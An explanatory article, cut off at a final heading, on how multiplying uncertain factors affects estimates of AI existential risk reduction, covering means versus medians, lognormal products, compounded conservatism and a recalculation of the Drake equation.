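# Multiplying uncertain factors in estimates of AI risk reduction

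## How an estimate of AI risk reduction is built by multiplication

An estimate of AI risk reduction quantifies how much a project, a grant or a career lowers the probability of an AI catastrophe, usually human extinction or something close to it. Such estimates are used mostly by people connected with effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money and careers to where they do the most good, to choose between charities, set budgets and decide what to do after university. Economists make similar calculations for whole countries. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, asks what share of national income would be worth spending to reduce the danger.

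Nobody can measure the quantity directly. A medical trial compares patients who took a drug with patients who did not, but there is only one world, as Sempere (2026), in *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions*, points out, and no one can rerun it without the project. Estimators therefore split the question into parts that they feel able to guess at, and multiply the guesses. Each number that goes into the multiplication is a factor. The simplest version has three:

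absolute risk reduction = probability of catastrophe × share of that probability that safety work could remove × the project's part in removing it

"Absolute" means the fall in the probability itself, say from 5% to 4.99%, rather than the fraction of the risk removed. To get an answer in lives or dollars, an estimator then multiplies by the number of people at stake and factors in a cost.

Published examples are scarce. *Is There An AI Safety GiveWell?*, a 2025 post whose title refers to a charity evaluator known for estimating the cost of saving a life, says this is because someone would have to make up several of the inputs, readers would dispute them, and different inputs would give radically different results. Two posts from April 2026 made such estimates despite these problems.

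### The value of one more researcher

*What is the Expected Value of Working on AI Safety?* (Hazem, 2026) estimates how large a donation to GiveWell's recommended charities would do as much good as the career of one additional early-career AI safety researcher. Hazem was a first-year university student choosing between safety research and earning money to give away, and tried to keep every assumption modest so that the estimate would be a lower bound.

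| Factor | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of an AI catastrophe | 0.75% | Hazem credited it to Samotsvety, a forecasting group |
| Fall in that risk for each doubling of all safety research so far | 5% of the risk | A suggestion in a forum comment |
| The researcher's output | 1.7 out of about 15,000 researcher-years, adjusted for quality | A career of 3.6 years; Norwegian data on academic productivity |
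| Part of that output that nobody else would have supplied | 30% | Hazem's judgement |
| People at stake | 90 billion | UN birth figures and a guess at other extinction risks |
| Cost of saving one life by donation | $4,000 | GiveWell's range of $3,000 to $5,500 |

Some of these factors are themselves calculated. The career lasts only 3.6 years because Hazem assumes that it ends when artificial general intelligence arrives, around 2033. Junior researchers count as 0.3 of an average researcher in their first two years and 0.7 in the next two, so the career equals about 1.7 years of an average researcher's work. For the population figure, Hazem assumes 3.3 billion births per generation and a 2% chance in each generation that something other than AI ends humanity, which gives 165 billion future people. Hazem gives even odds that an AI catastrophe would be permanent, so only half of them are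 counted. Adding the 8 billion people now alive gives roughly 90 billion.

Adding 1.7 researcher-years to 15,000 is about 0.00016 of a doubling. Multiplying that by the next three factors gives a reduction in the probability of catastrophe of about two in a hundred million. Across 90 billion people, that is about 1,650 lives, or $6.6 million at $4,000 each. Hazem's spreadsheet gives $13.6 million, so its formula evidently differs somewhere from the written explanation, but this factor of two is small compared with the uncertainty in the inputs. Hazem also discounts donations to about 74% of their face value, because advanced AI might soon end poverty anyway or kill the people the donations saved. With that discount, it would take about $5.1 million in donations a year to match the career.

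Every entry in the table is a point estimate, a single number with no stated uncertainty. Readers can choose other values from a menu, but the spreadsheet still takes one number per factor and returns one number. Hazem had the least confidence in the effect of research on risk, since nobody has measured it, and called the 30% "a judgment call, not a derivation of anything".

The 0.75% probability of an AI catastrophe had looked better sourced than other inputs, but it turned out to be wrong. In May 2026 a member of Samotsvety pointed out that the group's published figure was 25%, and that 0.75% was below even its lowest individual forecast. Hazem could not trace where the number had come from, warned that others were probably wrong too, and now stands by the post only as an illustration of what sceptical assumptions imply. An error in one factor changes the product by the same proportion,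 so replacing 0.75% with 25% and leaving everything else unchanged makes the estimated value of the career about 33 times as large.

Commenters also objected that the formula cannot represent research that does harm, because a product of positive numbers is always positive. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on AI risk, replied that the whole difficulty is getting the sign right. Michael Dickens, another commenter, argued that much past safety work had made AI easier to commercialise and so sped up its development. To address this, Hazem suggested assuming a 90% chance that each doubling of the field cuts the risk by 10%, and a 10% chance that it raises the risk by 10%. The average cut is then 8%, which barely changes the estimate. A reader who shares Dickens's view of past safety work would choose much less favourable odds.

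### Average and marginal impact

The other April post, *Estimates of the Expected Utility Gain of AI Safety Research*, appeared on the forum LessWrong and counts years of life. Its central case assumes that extinction would destroy about 500 billion years of life and that the field has a 50% chance of achieving a 5% reduction in risk. That yields 12.5 billion years, which the post divides among 2,500 researchers working for five years. Each year of one person's work then saves a million years of life, or one life for every five minutes of work. In the pessimistic case, a year of work saves about 40 years of life, lower by a factor of roughly 24,000. Most of the gap comes from replacing a 50% chance of a 5% reduction with a 1% chance of a 1% reduction. Fewer years of life at stake, a larger field and a longer research effort account for the rest. These are again point estimates, and the author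 concedes that they have "gigantic error bars".

The calculation contains no factor for how likely the catastrophe is. It applies the 5% directly to all the years of life at stake, which is right only if the field lowers the probability of catastrophe by five percentage points. If the field instead removes 5% of a 10% risk, the answer should be ten times smaller.

A more common mistake is to divide the field's total effect by the number of people in it. This gives the average impact, but someone choosing a career or a grant needs the marginal impact, which is the difference that one more person or dollar makes. The two can differ greatly. If the most promising problems attract researchers first, each new researcher adds less than the one before.

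An older post, *Microdooms averted by working on AI safety*, illustrates the gap between average and marginal impact. A microdoom is a one-in-a-million probability of existential catastrophe, so with 8 billion people alive, averting one saves 8,000 lives on average. The post assumes that an ideal workforce of 100,000 would lower the risk by 20 percentage points and that returns grow with the logarithm of the workforce, so *n* people remove 20% × ln *n* / ln 100,000. One person joining a field of 350 then averts 49 microdooms. The 350 people already there have removed about 10 percentage points of risk, an average of 290 microdooms each. Using that average for the newcomer would overstate their impact about sixfold.

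Hazem's method avoids this, because a fixed effect per doubling has diminishing returns built in. *Introducing Impact List*, a July 2026 post about a website that ranks philanthropists by the estimated good their donations do, acknowledges that the site does not yet separate average from marginal effectiveness. Sempere uses the average on purpose, because the effect of a whole field is large enough to have intuitions about while one researcher's effect is too small to picture, and because a selective training programme such as MATS probably produces people at least as good as the field's average. The people may well be that good, but their marginal effect also depends on how much useful work remains for them to do.

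### Factors with a ceiling and factors without one

Probabilities and shares cannot exceed 1. If the best guess for a probability is 5%, the true value can be at most 20 times as high, but it can be any number of times lower. Other quantities, such as the number of people who will ever live and the results a dollar buys, have no such limit.

A factor with no upper limit can dominate the product. The LessWrong post leaves out a planned optimistic case, in which people live for 10^100 years and the population grows by 2% a year throughout, because the numbers were too large for the calculator. *Reducing the nearterm risk of human extinction is not astronomically cost-effective* sets out a similar calculation that its author used to find convincing: a dollar lowers the risk by about 2 × 10^-13, the future holds 1.4 × 10^52 lives in expectation, and so a dollar saves 3 × 10^39 lives. With a factor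 that large, nothing anyone learns about AI makes a practical difference, because even a risk reduction a billion times smaller would save 3 × 10^30 lives per dollar.

Hazem kept the future population finite by assuming a constant risk of extinction from other causes. Counting in microdooms leaves the population out, so people who disagree greatly about its size can still compare projects.

### Uncertain values and chance events

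An estimator who replaces a point estimate with a distribution states how probable each possible value of the factor is. Estimators often summarize the distribution with a 90% interval, which runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile. This means they see a 5% chance that the true value is below the interval and a 5% chance that it is above. The rare values at either extreme are called the distribution's tails.

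The middle of a range of possible values can be given as the median or the mean. The median is the value that the quantity is equally likely to be above or below, and the mean, or expected value, is the average of all possible values weighted by their probabilities. In a survey of 2,778 AI researchers that Hazem cites, the median answer for the probability of catastrophe was 5% and the mean was about 9%, because a minority of very high answers raised the mean but not the median.

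Multiplying distributions by hand is rarely practical, so estimators use Monte Carlo simulation. A computer draws a random value for each factor, multiplies the values, records the product and repeats this many thousands of times. The collected products show the distribution of the result. Sempere supplied ranges for such a calculation: the AI safety community has lowered existential risk by 0.01% to 2%, it has 300 to 10,000 members, each costs $70,000 to $150,000 a year, and they have worked for three to seven years on average. The median cost of removing a hundredth of a percentage point of risk is $26.7 million and the mean is about $94 billion, so a reader who saw only one of these figures could get a very different impression of the field from a reader who saw only the other. When the same model's results are expressed as risk removed per million dollars, the mean is less than four times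 the median.

Doubt about a factor's value is different from chance in how events turn out, though the two are easily confused. A 5% probability of catastrophe describes chance, while the distribution describes doubt about whether 5% is right. Someone who thinks the probability is equally likely to be 1% or 9% should put the overall chance of catastrophe at 5%, the mean of the two. The later factors also involve chance, though less obviously. A project certain to remove a thousandth of the avoidable risk has the same expected effect as one with a one-in-a-thousand chance of removing all of it, although the second will almost surely achieve nothing. In a model by the research organisation Rethink Priorities, for instance, the default settings for a small AI project include a 96.4% chance of no effect.

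### An illustrative programme

A made-up safety programme with three factors is enough to show how multiplication treats uncertainty of this size.

| Factor | Median | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of an AI catastrophe without further safety work | 5% | 0.5% to 50% |
| Share of that probability that further safety work could remove | 2% | 0.2% to 20% |
| The programme's part in removing it | 0.1% | 0.01% to 1% |

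Each interval runs from a tenth of the median to ten times the median, a span of two orders of magnitude (factors of ten). Intervals this wide seem reasonable because the forecasts of catastrophe discussed around Hazem's post range from 0.38% to 25%, and Sempere's range for the effect of the whole field is even wider. The third factor has to be the programme's marginal contribution, meaning the part of the avoidable risk that would remain if the programme did not exist, whatever the programme's share of the field's staff or budget.

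All three factors are probabilities or shares, so none can exceed 100%. Intervals whose ends are the same multiple above and below the middle suggest a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the quantity follows a bell curve. But a lognormal has no upper limit, and one fitted to the first row would put about 1.6% of its probability above 100%. Sempere recommends lognormals for unbounded quantities and beta distributions, which stay between 0 and 1, for probabilities and shares.

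The product of the medians is 0.05 × 0.02 × 0.001, or one in a million. With those values, the programme would lower the probability of catastrophe from 5% to 4.9999%, a reduction of one microdoom, though the mean of the product is many times larger.

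## What multiplication does to means, medians and ranges

Multiplying the medians of the illustrative programme's factors gives one in a million, but the mean of the product is about 19 times that. The explanation starts with how means behave when the factors are independent, that is, when learning the value of one gives no information about the others.

### Means multiply exactly

Suppose the person who thinks the probability of catastrophe is equally likely to be 1% or 9% (a mean of 5%) also thinks safety work is equally likely to remove 1% or 3% of that probability (a mean of 2%). If the two factors are independent, the four possible products are equally likely: 0.01%, 0.03%, 0.09% and 0.27%. Their mean is 0.1%, which equals 5% × 2%.

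The mean of a product of independent factors is the product of their means, whatever their distributions. If one factor is held at some value *x*, independence means the other factor's mean doesn't change, so the average product is *x* times that mean. Averaging over all possible values of *x* gives the product of the two means, and repeating the step extends the rule to more factors. *Making better estimates with scarce information*, a forum post on rough estimation, states the rule for normal and lognormal distributions. The rule can fail when the factors are not independent. *On the Exact Covariance of Products of Random Variables* (Bohrnstedt and Goldberger, 1969) shows that the mean of a product of two factors is the product of their means plus their covariance, which is positive when the factors tend to be high together and zero when they are independent.

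Even large uncertainty is therefore not, by itself, a reason to distrust a product of means. NASA engineers rely on this when they estimate the chance of losing a spacecraft. They often use only the mean probability of each component failure, and multiply these means where several failures have to coincide. Collier and Reistle (2024), in *Accounting for Point Estimate Uncertainty in Space Systems Reliability & Risk Analysis*, describe five conditions that make the resulting point estimate differ from the mean in a simulation: too few random draws, correlated failures, probabilities above 1 that the software cuts off, division by an uncertain number, and long missions, over which the chance of failure levels off as it nears 1. Wide uncertainty is not one of the five, although it makes several of them worse.

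Even a correct mean doesn't show how the possible values are spread. Three of the four combinations in the example fall below the mean of 0.1%, so someone who learns the true values should not expect to find the mean. Some questions also depend on the whole distribution. *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, 2018) includes a toy model of alien life in which point estimates give the right average number of life-bearing stars in a galaxy, 100, but put the chance of an empty galaxy below 10^-43. Using the full distributions gives a chance of about 21%.

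### How fast the spread grows

The usual measure of spread is the variance, the average squared distance from the mean, or its square root, the standard deviation. For products it is easier to work with the coefficient of variation (CV), which is the standard deviation divided by the mean. The statistician Leo Goodman published an exact rule for two factors in 1960. Goodman (1961), in *A Note on the Exact Variance of Products*, extended it to any number of independent factors, and noted that a 1952 paper by Shellard already contained the general formula:

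1 + CV² of the product = (1 + CV² of factor 1) × (1 + CV² of factor 2) × …

The variance of a quantity is the mean of its square minus the square of its mean, so 1 + CV² is the mean of the square divided by the square of the mean. If the factors are independent, their squares are too, and the means of the squares multiply. The squares of the means also multiply, so their ratio, 1 + CV², multiplies too.

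In the example above, the probability of catastrophe has a mean of 5% and a standard deviation of 4 percentage points, so its CV is 0.8. The avoidable share has a CV of 0.5. Adding 1 to each squared CV gives 1.64 and 1.25, which multiply to 2.05. The CV of the product is therefore the square root of 1.05, or about 1.02, so its standard deviation is slightly larger than its mean. Bohrnstedt and Goldberger found that the two-factor rule holds even without full independence, as long as the mean and variance of one factor stay the same whatever the value of the other.

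When uncertainties are small, people often estimate the CV of a product by adding the squared CVs of its factors and taking the square root. This is a close approximation for three factors with a CV of 10% each, giving 17.3% when the product's actual CV is 17.4%. The result is far too low for factors as uncertain as those in the illustrative programme, which each have a CV of 2.47 if they are lognormal. For the product of three such factors, the shortcut gives a CV of 4.3, while Goodman's rule gives 18.9.

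### Logarithms and the lognormal distribution

A standard deviation 18.9 times the mean is hard to picture, because the quantity cannot go below zero and most of its values must lie close to zero. The spread is easier to picture in logarithms. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms of its factors, and if the factors are independent, the means and variances of those logarithms both add. If each logarithm is also normally distributed, so is their sum. A product of any number of independent lognormal factors is therefore exactly lognormal, as StatProofBook's *The product of independent log-normal random variables is a log-normal random variable* shows.

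A lognormal distribution has two parameters, the mean μ and the standard deviation σ of the variable's natural logarithm. The logarithm is normally distributed, so 90% of its probability lies within 1.645σ of μ. If the 90% interval runs from a tenth of the median to ten times the median, 1.645σ equals the natural logarithm of 10, which is 2.303, and σ is 1.40. All three factors of the illustrative programme have this σ because their intervals have the same relative width.

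For the product, the three variances add up to 3 × 1.96 = 5.88, so σ is √5.88 ≈ 2.42. The other values follow from standard formulas. The last column is in microdooms.

| | Formula | Probability of catastrophe | Avoidable share | Programme's part | Product (microdooms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely value (mode) | e^(μ − σ²) | 0.70% | 0.28% | 0.014% | 0.0028 |
| 5th percentile | e^(μ − 1.645σ) | 0.5% | 0.2% | 0.01% | 0.019 |
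| Median | e^μ | 5% | 2% | 0.1% | 1 |
| Mean | e^(μ + σ²/2) | 13.3% | 5.3% | 0.27% | 18.9 |
| 95th percentile | e^(μ + 1.645σ) | 50% | 20% | 1% | 54 |

Slob (1994) pointed out in *Uncertainty Analysis in Multiplicative Models* that this arithmetic requires only a desk calculator, not a Monte Carlo simulation.

Each factor's mean is e^0.98, or 2.66, times its median. The mean is higher because a lognormal is symmetrical on a logarithmic scale, so high values raise the mean more than low values reduce it. For example, ten times the median and a tenth of the median are equally far from it on that scale, but their average is about five times the median. Multiplying three factors also multiplies these ratios, so the product's mean is e^(3 × 0.98), or 18.9, times its median.

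Multiplying the medians of 5%, 2% and 0.1% gives one microdoom, which is the correct median of the product. Using it as the programme's expected effect, however, understates the mean by a factor of 19. It would also be a mistake to treat the mean, 18.9 microdooms, as the typical outcome, because the product has only an 11% chance of exceeding it and a 50% chance of falling below one microdoom. A single factor has a 24% chance of exceeding its own mean. This chance shrinks as more factors are multiplied, because the mean of a lognormal is σ/2 standard deviations above the median on a logarithmic scale, and σ grows with each factor. With ten factors like these, the mean would be about 18,000 times the median, and the product would exceed its mean about 1.3% of the time.

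The most likely value is even less useful. In the table, the product's mode is 0.0028 microdooms, and less than 1% of the probability lies below it. The mode is the peak of the curve when the horizontal axis shows the reduction itself, and the curve is tallest near zero, where many small values are close together. Multiplying the most likely values of the three factors would give an estimate of the programme's effect that is about one seven-thousandth of the mean.

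### Ranges grow more slowly than people expect

For the illustrative programme, the 90% interval for the product is 0.019 to 54 microdooms, a factor of about 54 either way. Multiplying the three low ends together and the three high ends together gives a range that is too wide: 0.001 to 1,000 microdooms, a factor of 1,000 either way.

The shortcut of multiplying the ends of the intervals goes wrong because independent factors are rarely all extreme in the same direction. Each factor has a 5% chance of exceeding its 95th percentile, so the chance that all three do is one in 8,000. Other combinations can also take the product past 1,000 microdooms, such as one factor far above its interval and the others moderately high, but the total chance of exceeding 1,000 is still only 0.2%. Multiplying the high ends therefore gives roughly the product's 99.8th percentile, which can be mistaken for its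 95th.

When lognormal factors are multiplied, the distance from the product's median to either end of its interval, in orders of magnitude, is the square root of the sum of the factors' squared distances. Here each of the three factors has a distance of one order of magnitude, so the product's is √3, or 1.73, which puts each end a factor of 10^1.73, or 54, from the median. The top of each factor's interval is therefore 100 times the bottom, while the top of the product's interval is about 2,910 times the bottom, compared with a million times with the shortcut. Grilo (2024) works an example with exactly this spread in *Expected value and uncertainty without full Monte Carlo simulations*.

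Because of the squaring, the widest factor has a disproportionate effect on the width of the product's interval. Suppose the programme's part in removing the risk were uncertain by a factor of 100 either way instead of ten. The product's interval would then extend √6 = 2.45 orders of magnitude either way, a factor of 281. Learning the exact probability of catastrophe would reduce that factor only to 172, while learning the programme's exact part would reduce it to 26.

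Risk assessors call the shortcut compounded conservatism. They sometimes enter a cautious upper percentile for every input to avoid understating a danger. *A Note on Compounded Conservatism* calculates how much more extreme than intended the result becomes when the inputs are independent lognormals. Optimistic and pessimistic scenarios have the same problem whenever their inputs are independent. The pessimistic case in the LessWrong post on the value of safety research was so far below the central case partly because it lowered almost every input at once. Such a case may be possible, but much less probable than any one of its inputs. The shortcut would be right if all the factors rose and fell together.

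### How many draws a simulation needs

An estimator whose factors are not lognormal usually has to simulate, and can then use Goodman's rule to judge roughly how many draws to take. The typical relative error in a simulated mean is the CV divided by the square root of the number of draws. Collier and Reistle simulated a single lognormal with a mean of 0.10 and a 95th percentile five times its median. The simulated mean was off by 21.5% with 20 draws and by 1% with 20,000.

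The illustrative programme's product is far more spread out. With 10,000 draws, the typical error in the mean is still 19%, and reducing it to 1% takes about 3.6 million. Most runs give a mean that is too low, and an occasional run gives one that is much too high, because rare large draws supply much of the mean. Clark University's *Random multiplicative processes*, a teaching page for physics students, likewise says that the average fluctuates greatly as a simulation starts to pick up rare events, and settles only when it has sampled enough of them. The median is much easier to estimate, so a run can produce a reliable median and an unreliable mean.

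### What a best guess stands for

All of this assumes that the estimator knows whether a best guess is a mean, a median or a mode. People used to the bell curve may never have had to ask, since all three are equal there. In *Uncertainty Estimation Cheat Sheet for Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, Britton, Al Hassan and Ring consider a component with a reported failure rate of 50 per million hours. They fit a lognormal whose 95th percentile is nine times its median, which makes it slightly narrower than the factors in the illustrative programme. The mean failure rate is then 50 if the reported figure is the mean, 122 if it is the median, and 727 if it is the mode. In a made-up comparison between a proven design and a retrofitted one with a backup, they found that the choice of interpretation could decide which design looked safer.

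The expected reduction from the illustrative programme differs 19-fold depending on whether 5%, 2% and 0.1% are medians or means. If they are medians, which is the programme's assumption, the expected reduction is 18.9 microdooms. If they are means, it is exactly one microdoom, and the median is about 0.05. Reading them as modes gives nonsense, because the mean probability of catastrophe would be 95% and its 95th percentile would be 355%.

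Britton and colleagues recommend treating a reported value as the median by default, because widening the interval then leaves the median unchanged. This is sensible for failure rates from a handbook but not for forecasts. A forecaster who says there is a 5% chance of catastrophe, after considering how that number might be wrong, has already reported a mean. Fitting a wide lognormal with 5% as its median would raise that forecaster's overall probability to 13.3% without any new evidence. The illustrative programme suits someone who thinks the true probability is as likely to be above 5% as below it, and who would bet on catastrophe at 13%. Anyone who would bet at 5% needs a distribution with a lower median, 1.9% if the relative width stays the same.

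Even with the medians and ranges fixed, the product's mean depends on how much probability the estimator assigns to each range. Suppose each range runs from a tenth of the factor's median to ten times that median. If these are 95% intervals, the product's mean is about 8 times its median. If they are 90% intervals, it is 19 times the median, and if they are 80% intervals, it is 127 times, or about 64 times if no factor can exceed 100%. Few people can tell whether a range they have in mind holds 80% or 90% of the probability. According to Britton and colleagues, experts asked for a 5th and a 95th percentile tend to give values closer to the 25th and the 75th, particularly for rare events. If that is also true of people who guess at AI risk, their stated intervals are too narrow and their means too low.

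### Dividing by an uncertain number

Estimates of cost-effectiveness often end with a division, and the mean of a quotient generally differs from the quotient of the means. If *y* is positive and uncertain, the mean of 1/*y* is larger than 1 divided by the mean of *y*. For a lognormal, it is larger by a factor of 1 + CV², where CV is the standard deviation of *y* divided by its mean. In an example by Collier and Reistle, two independent lognormals both have a mean of 0.10, so dividing one mean by the other gives 1, but the mean of the quotient is 2.6.

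Suppose the illustrative programme is known to cost $10 million. Dividing $10 million by the expected reduction of 18.9 microdooms gives about $530,000 per microdoom. Averaging the cost per microdoom over all possible values of the reduction gives $189 million, 357 times as much. Both calculations are correct. The second figure is higher mainly because the programme might achieve almost nothing, which would make the cost per microdoom extremely high even though the programme would still cost only $10 million. The same thing happened in Sempere's estimate of the whole field, where the mean cost was about 3,500 times the median.

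In a comment on *Making better estimates with scarce information*, Vasco Grilo recommends calculating benefits per unit of cost rather than cost per unit of benefit. Multiplying the expected benefit per dollar by a budget gives the expected benefit, but dividing the budget by the expected cost per unit of benefit doesn't give a meaningful result.

### Probabilities above 100%

The lognormal for the probability of catastrophe exceeds 100% in only 1.6% of draws, but those draws account for 23% of the factor's mean.

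Grilo suggests either capping the factor, so that every draw above 100% counts as 100%, or discarding the impossible draws. Capping lowers the mean probability of catastrophe from 13.3% to 11.9%, and discarding lowers it to 10.4%. Capping treats the 1.6% of draws above 100% as belief that catastrophe is certain, while discarding spreads that probability over all the lower values. The avoidable share needs a smaller correction, since only 0.3% of its draws exceed 100%. Capping both factors lowers the mean of the product from 18.9 to 16.3 microdooms and barely changes the median.

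The problem is minor for the illustrative programme, but it grows quickly as the middle of the distribution approaches 1. Collier and Reistle take a lognormal with a mean of 0.50 and a 95th percentile five times its median, and find that discarding the draws above 1 lowers the mean to 0.33. After such a cut, the estimator is no longer using the distribution they intended. Collier and Reistle advise against modelling probabilities with any distribution that often needs such cuts, which is a reason to follow Sempere's advice and use a beta distribution for any probability that could plausibly be high.

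### Why products tend towards a lognormal

So far the product has been lognormal because the factors were, but a product of many independent positive factors tends towards a lognormal almost whatever the factors' distributions. This is because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the factors' logarithms, and by the central limit theorem a sum of many independent quantities tends towards a bell curve. *Topics in Probability, Parametric Estimation and Stochastic Calculus* (2025) proves the result for factors that all have the same distribution, and observes that variations on the argument explain many of the lognormals found in nature and society. *Some Properties of Joint Probability Distributions* (2013) uses a version that allows each factor its own distribution, and applies it to products of many probabilities.

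Estimates of AI risk reduction meet the conditions poorly. The theorem requires many factors, and most of these estimates have between three and ten. It also requires that no single factor account for most of the variance of the product's logarithm. If safety work will either remove a fifth of the risk or do practically nothing, and the other factors are known to within a factor of two, the product's distribution has two separate humps, because the other factors vary too little to merge them.

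Even where the theorem describes the middle of the distribution well, it can give the wrong mean. The toy model of alien life multiplies nine factors, each equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 0.2. Each factor has a mean of 0.1, so the product has a mean of one in a billion. A lognormal with the same log mean and log variance as the product has a median about 28% too low, which is tolerable for most purposes. But its mean is 5.7 times too high, and with twenty factors it would be 48 times too high. The lognormal has a long upper tail that the true product lacks, because no factor can exceed 0.2.

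According to *Extreme deviations and applications*, the product of a finite number of factors with the same distribution becomes extremely large mainly when all of the factors are large together, under certain conditions on the distribution's shape. The probability of this depends on the upper tail of each factor, which the central limit theorem does not describe. To estimate the mean, it is therefore better to multiply the means of the actual factors than to fit a lognormal to the product and use its mean.

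### When medians are too high

In the illustrative programme, multiplying medians makes the project look worse than it is because of the shape of the factors' distributions. Factors with differently shaped distributions can make it look better than it is. If the factors are independent, the mean of their product equals the product of their medians multiplied by each factor's ratio of mean to median. Factors with means above their medians therefore raise the mean of the product relative to the product of the medians, and factors with means below their medians lower it.

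The mean of an uncertain small probability is usually above its median, because the true value could be many times higher than the median. A factor with a median of 95% could be at most 5 percentage points higher but up to 95 points lower, so uncertainty about it mostly lowers the mean.

Suppose a plan succeeds only if six conditions hold, and the estimator is fairly confident in all of them. For each condition, there is a 3/4 chance that its probability is 95% and a 1/4 chance that the estimator has misunderstood something and the probability is only 10%. The median for each condition is 95%, and the product of the six medians is 73.5%. The mean for each is 73.75%, and the product of the six means is 16%. The plan's overall chance of success is the product of the means, so multiplying the medians overstates it by a factor of 4.6.

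The 73.5% is the product's highest possible value, and it has only an 18% probability because it requires the estimator to have understood all six conditions correctly. One misunderstanding lowers the product to 7.7%, which is the actual median, and two lower it to below 1%. Medians multiply for lognormals because their logarithms are symmetrical around the middle. When the logarithms are lopsided, as they are here, the product of the medians can be far from both the mean and the median of the product.

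A single estimate can contain factors of both kinds. If the illustrative programme also depended on these six conditions, the product of all nine medians would be 0.74 microdooms and the mean would be 3.0 microdooms. Multiplying medians would then understate the programme's expected effect by a factor of 4 instead of 19, because the two errors partly cancel.

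## The Drake equation recalculated with full distributions

The best-known case in which full distributions overturned a conclusion drawn from point estimates comes from astronomy. In 1961 the American astronomer Frank Drake proposed a formula with seven factors for *N*, the number of civilisations in the Milky Way whose signals people on Earth could detect:

*N* = stars formed per year × share of stars with planets × habitable planets per star that has planets × share of habitable planets on which life begins × share of those on which intelligence evolves × share of those that send detectable signals × years for which they send them

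The first six factors multiply to give the number of new signalling civilisations per year. Multiplying that by how long they last gives *N*, the number that exist at any one time, just as a village with ten births a year, where everyone lives to 80, settles at 800 inhabitants. Prantzos (2013), in *A joint analysis of the Drake equation and the Fermi paradox*, points out that *N* can be below 1, in which case a typical civilisation falls silent before the next one appears.

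Published values of *N* differ enormously. Prantzos cites two estimates from 1963 of one and two million civilisations, and others from 1962 and 1981 of fewer than 100. Until recently, astronomers could measure only the rate of star formation. They now have statistics on planets too, but the last four factors remain guesses.

The high estimates conflict with the fact that nobody has found a trace of another civilisation. A civilisation that arose millions of years before ours would have had time to spread across the galaxy, and in 1950 the physicist Enrico Fermi asked where everybody was. This conflict is called the Fermi paradox, and writers have tried to resolve it by supposing that civilisations hide, destroy themselves or keep Earth as a zoo. Sandberg and colleagues argue that no such explanation is needed, because the expectation of a crowded galaxy came from multiplying point estimates.

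### A toy galaxy

In the toy model of alien life described earlier, each of 100 billion stars must pass nine tests to have a civilisation, and the nine factors are the probabilities of passing each test. If every factor is set to its mean of 0.1, each star has a one-in-a-billion chance of having a civilisation. The chance that no star has one is then (1 − 10^-9)^(10^11), which is about e^-100, or 3.7 × 10^-44.

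The simulation instead calculates the chance of an empty galaxy separately for each draw of the nine factors. The average over many draws is 21.45%.

Both calculations give a mean of 100 civilisations, but only 18% of draws give more than that, and 25% give an expected number below one. The median is about 9, and the geometric mean of *N*, found by averaging its logarithm, is about 6.

### Why the mean does not settle whether the galaxy is empty

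If the factors imply *N* civilisations on average, and each star's outcome is independent of the others, the chance that there are none at all is roughly e^-*N*:

| Expected number of civilisations | Chance of none |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90% |
| 1 | 37% |
| 10 | 0.005% |
| 100 | 3.7 × 10^-44 |

The chance of an empty galaxy falls steeply as *N* rises from zero, and is then practically zero. Raising *N* from 100 to 1,000 hardly changes it, but lowering *N* from 100 to 0.1 raises it to 90%. The chance can therefore be large even when the mean of *N* is high. If *N* is equally likely to be 0.1 or 199.9, its mean is 100, but the chance of an empty galaxy is 45%.

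This is an instance of Jensen's inequality. When a curve bends upwards, as e^-*N* does, the average of its values is at least as high as its value at the average. Putting the mean of *N* into the formula can therefore only understate the chance of an empty galaxy, and the error tends to grow as *N* becomes more uncertain.

Slate Star Codex's *SSC Journal Club* (2018), a blog post by the psychiatrist Scott Alexander, illustrates the point with an example in which God flips a coin and makes 10 billion alien civilisations if it lands heads and none if it lands tails. The mean is 5 billion, but someone who finds no aliens has no reason to be puzzled, because the coin must have landed tails. Alexander calls the mean meaningless here, which is too strong. It would be the right number for pricing a bet that paid a dollar per civilisation, but it doesn't give the probability that there are none.

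### An earlier attempt with narrower ranges

Maccone put distributions into the Drake equation before Sandberg and colleagues did. In 2008, as he recounts in *SETI and Darwinian Evolution Merged Mathematically*, he gave each factor a mean and a standard deviation. He then took logarithms and used the central limit theorem to treat *N* as lognormal.

The Defense Intelligence Agency's *An Introduction to the Statistical Drake Equation* (2010) multiplies seven point estimates to get 3,500 civilisations. It then replaces each estimate with a distribution and approximates the product with a lognormal, which has a mode of about 250, a median of 1,740 and a mean of 4,590. It presents the higher mean as grounds for hope of finding aliens. But each distribution has the original point estimate as its mean, so if the factors are independent, the mean of the product is still 3,500. The extra 1,090 civilisations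 come from the lognormal approximation, whose upper tail is too long.

The example also does not resolve the Fermi paradox. Its share of habitable planets with life has a mean of 50% and a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, and the ranges for most other factors are similarly narrow. With these inputs, *N* falls below 1 in only about one draw in 2,750. Distributions make an empty galaxy likely only if they allow *N* to be very small, and whether they should depends on biology rather than statistics.

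### Resampling published estimates

Sandberg and colleagues first worked from published estimates of each of the seven factors. They picked one estimate at random for each factor, multiplied the picks, and repeated this many times. Each product is a synthetic estimate. It might combine one author's rate of star formation with a second author's chance of life and a third's lifespan for civilisations, so it need not resemble any total that anyone has proposed.

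The synthetic estimates have a mean of 53 million civilisations in the galaxy and a median of 100. In 30% of them *N* is below 1, and in about 10% it is below 10^-10, which Sandberg and colleagues take to mean that we are alone in the observable universe. Researchers who took each other's published views seriously should therefore not have been very surprised to find no sign of other civilisations, despite the high mean.

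Mixing estimates from different authors breaks the link between factors that arises when one person fills in all seven and adjusts some, perhaps unconsciously, until the result looks reasonable. However, the spread of the results then reflects disagreement among people who chose to publish, not how uncertain any one of them should be. Sandberg and colleagues accept this. They think the literature is too confident and leans towards optimism, since people who doubt that aliens exist seldom publish estimates, but they argue that even these estimates leave a substantial chance of an empty galaxy.

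A critic also tried to trace seven of the lowest values in the data for the origin of life and of intelligence, and found that four of the six that could be checked had been misreported. One of the four was an estimate for three factors combined, and its author had based it on the absence of alien probes, which the calculation is supposed to leave out. According to Sandberg and colleagues, the overall picture holds without the most pessimistic estimates. Their second method does not depend on them.

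### The authors' own distributions

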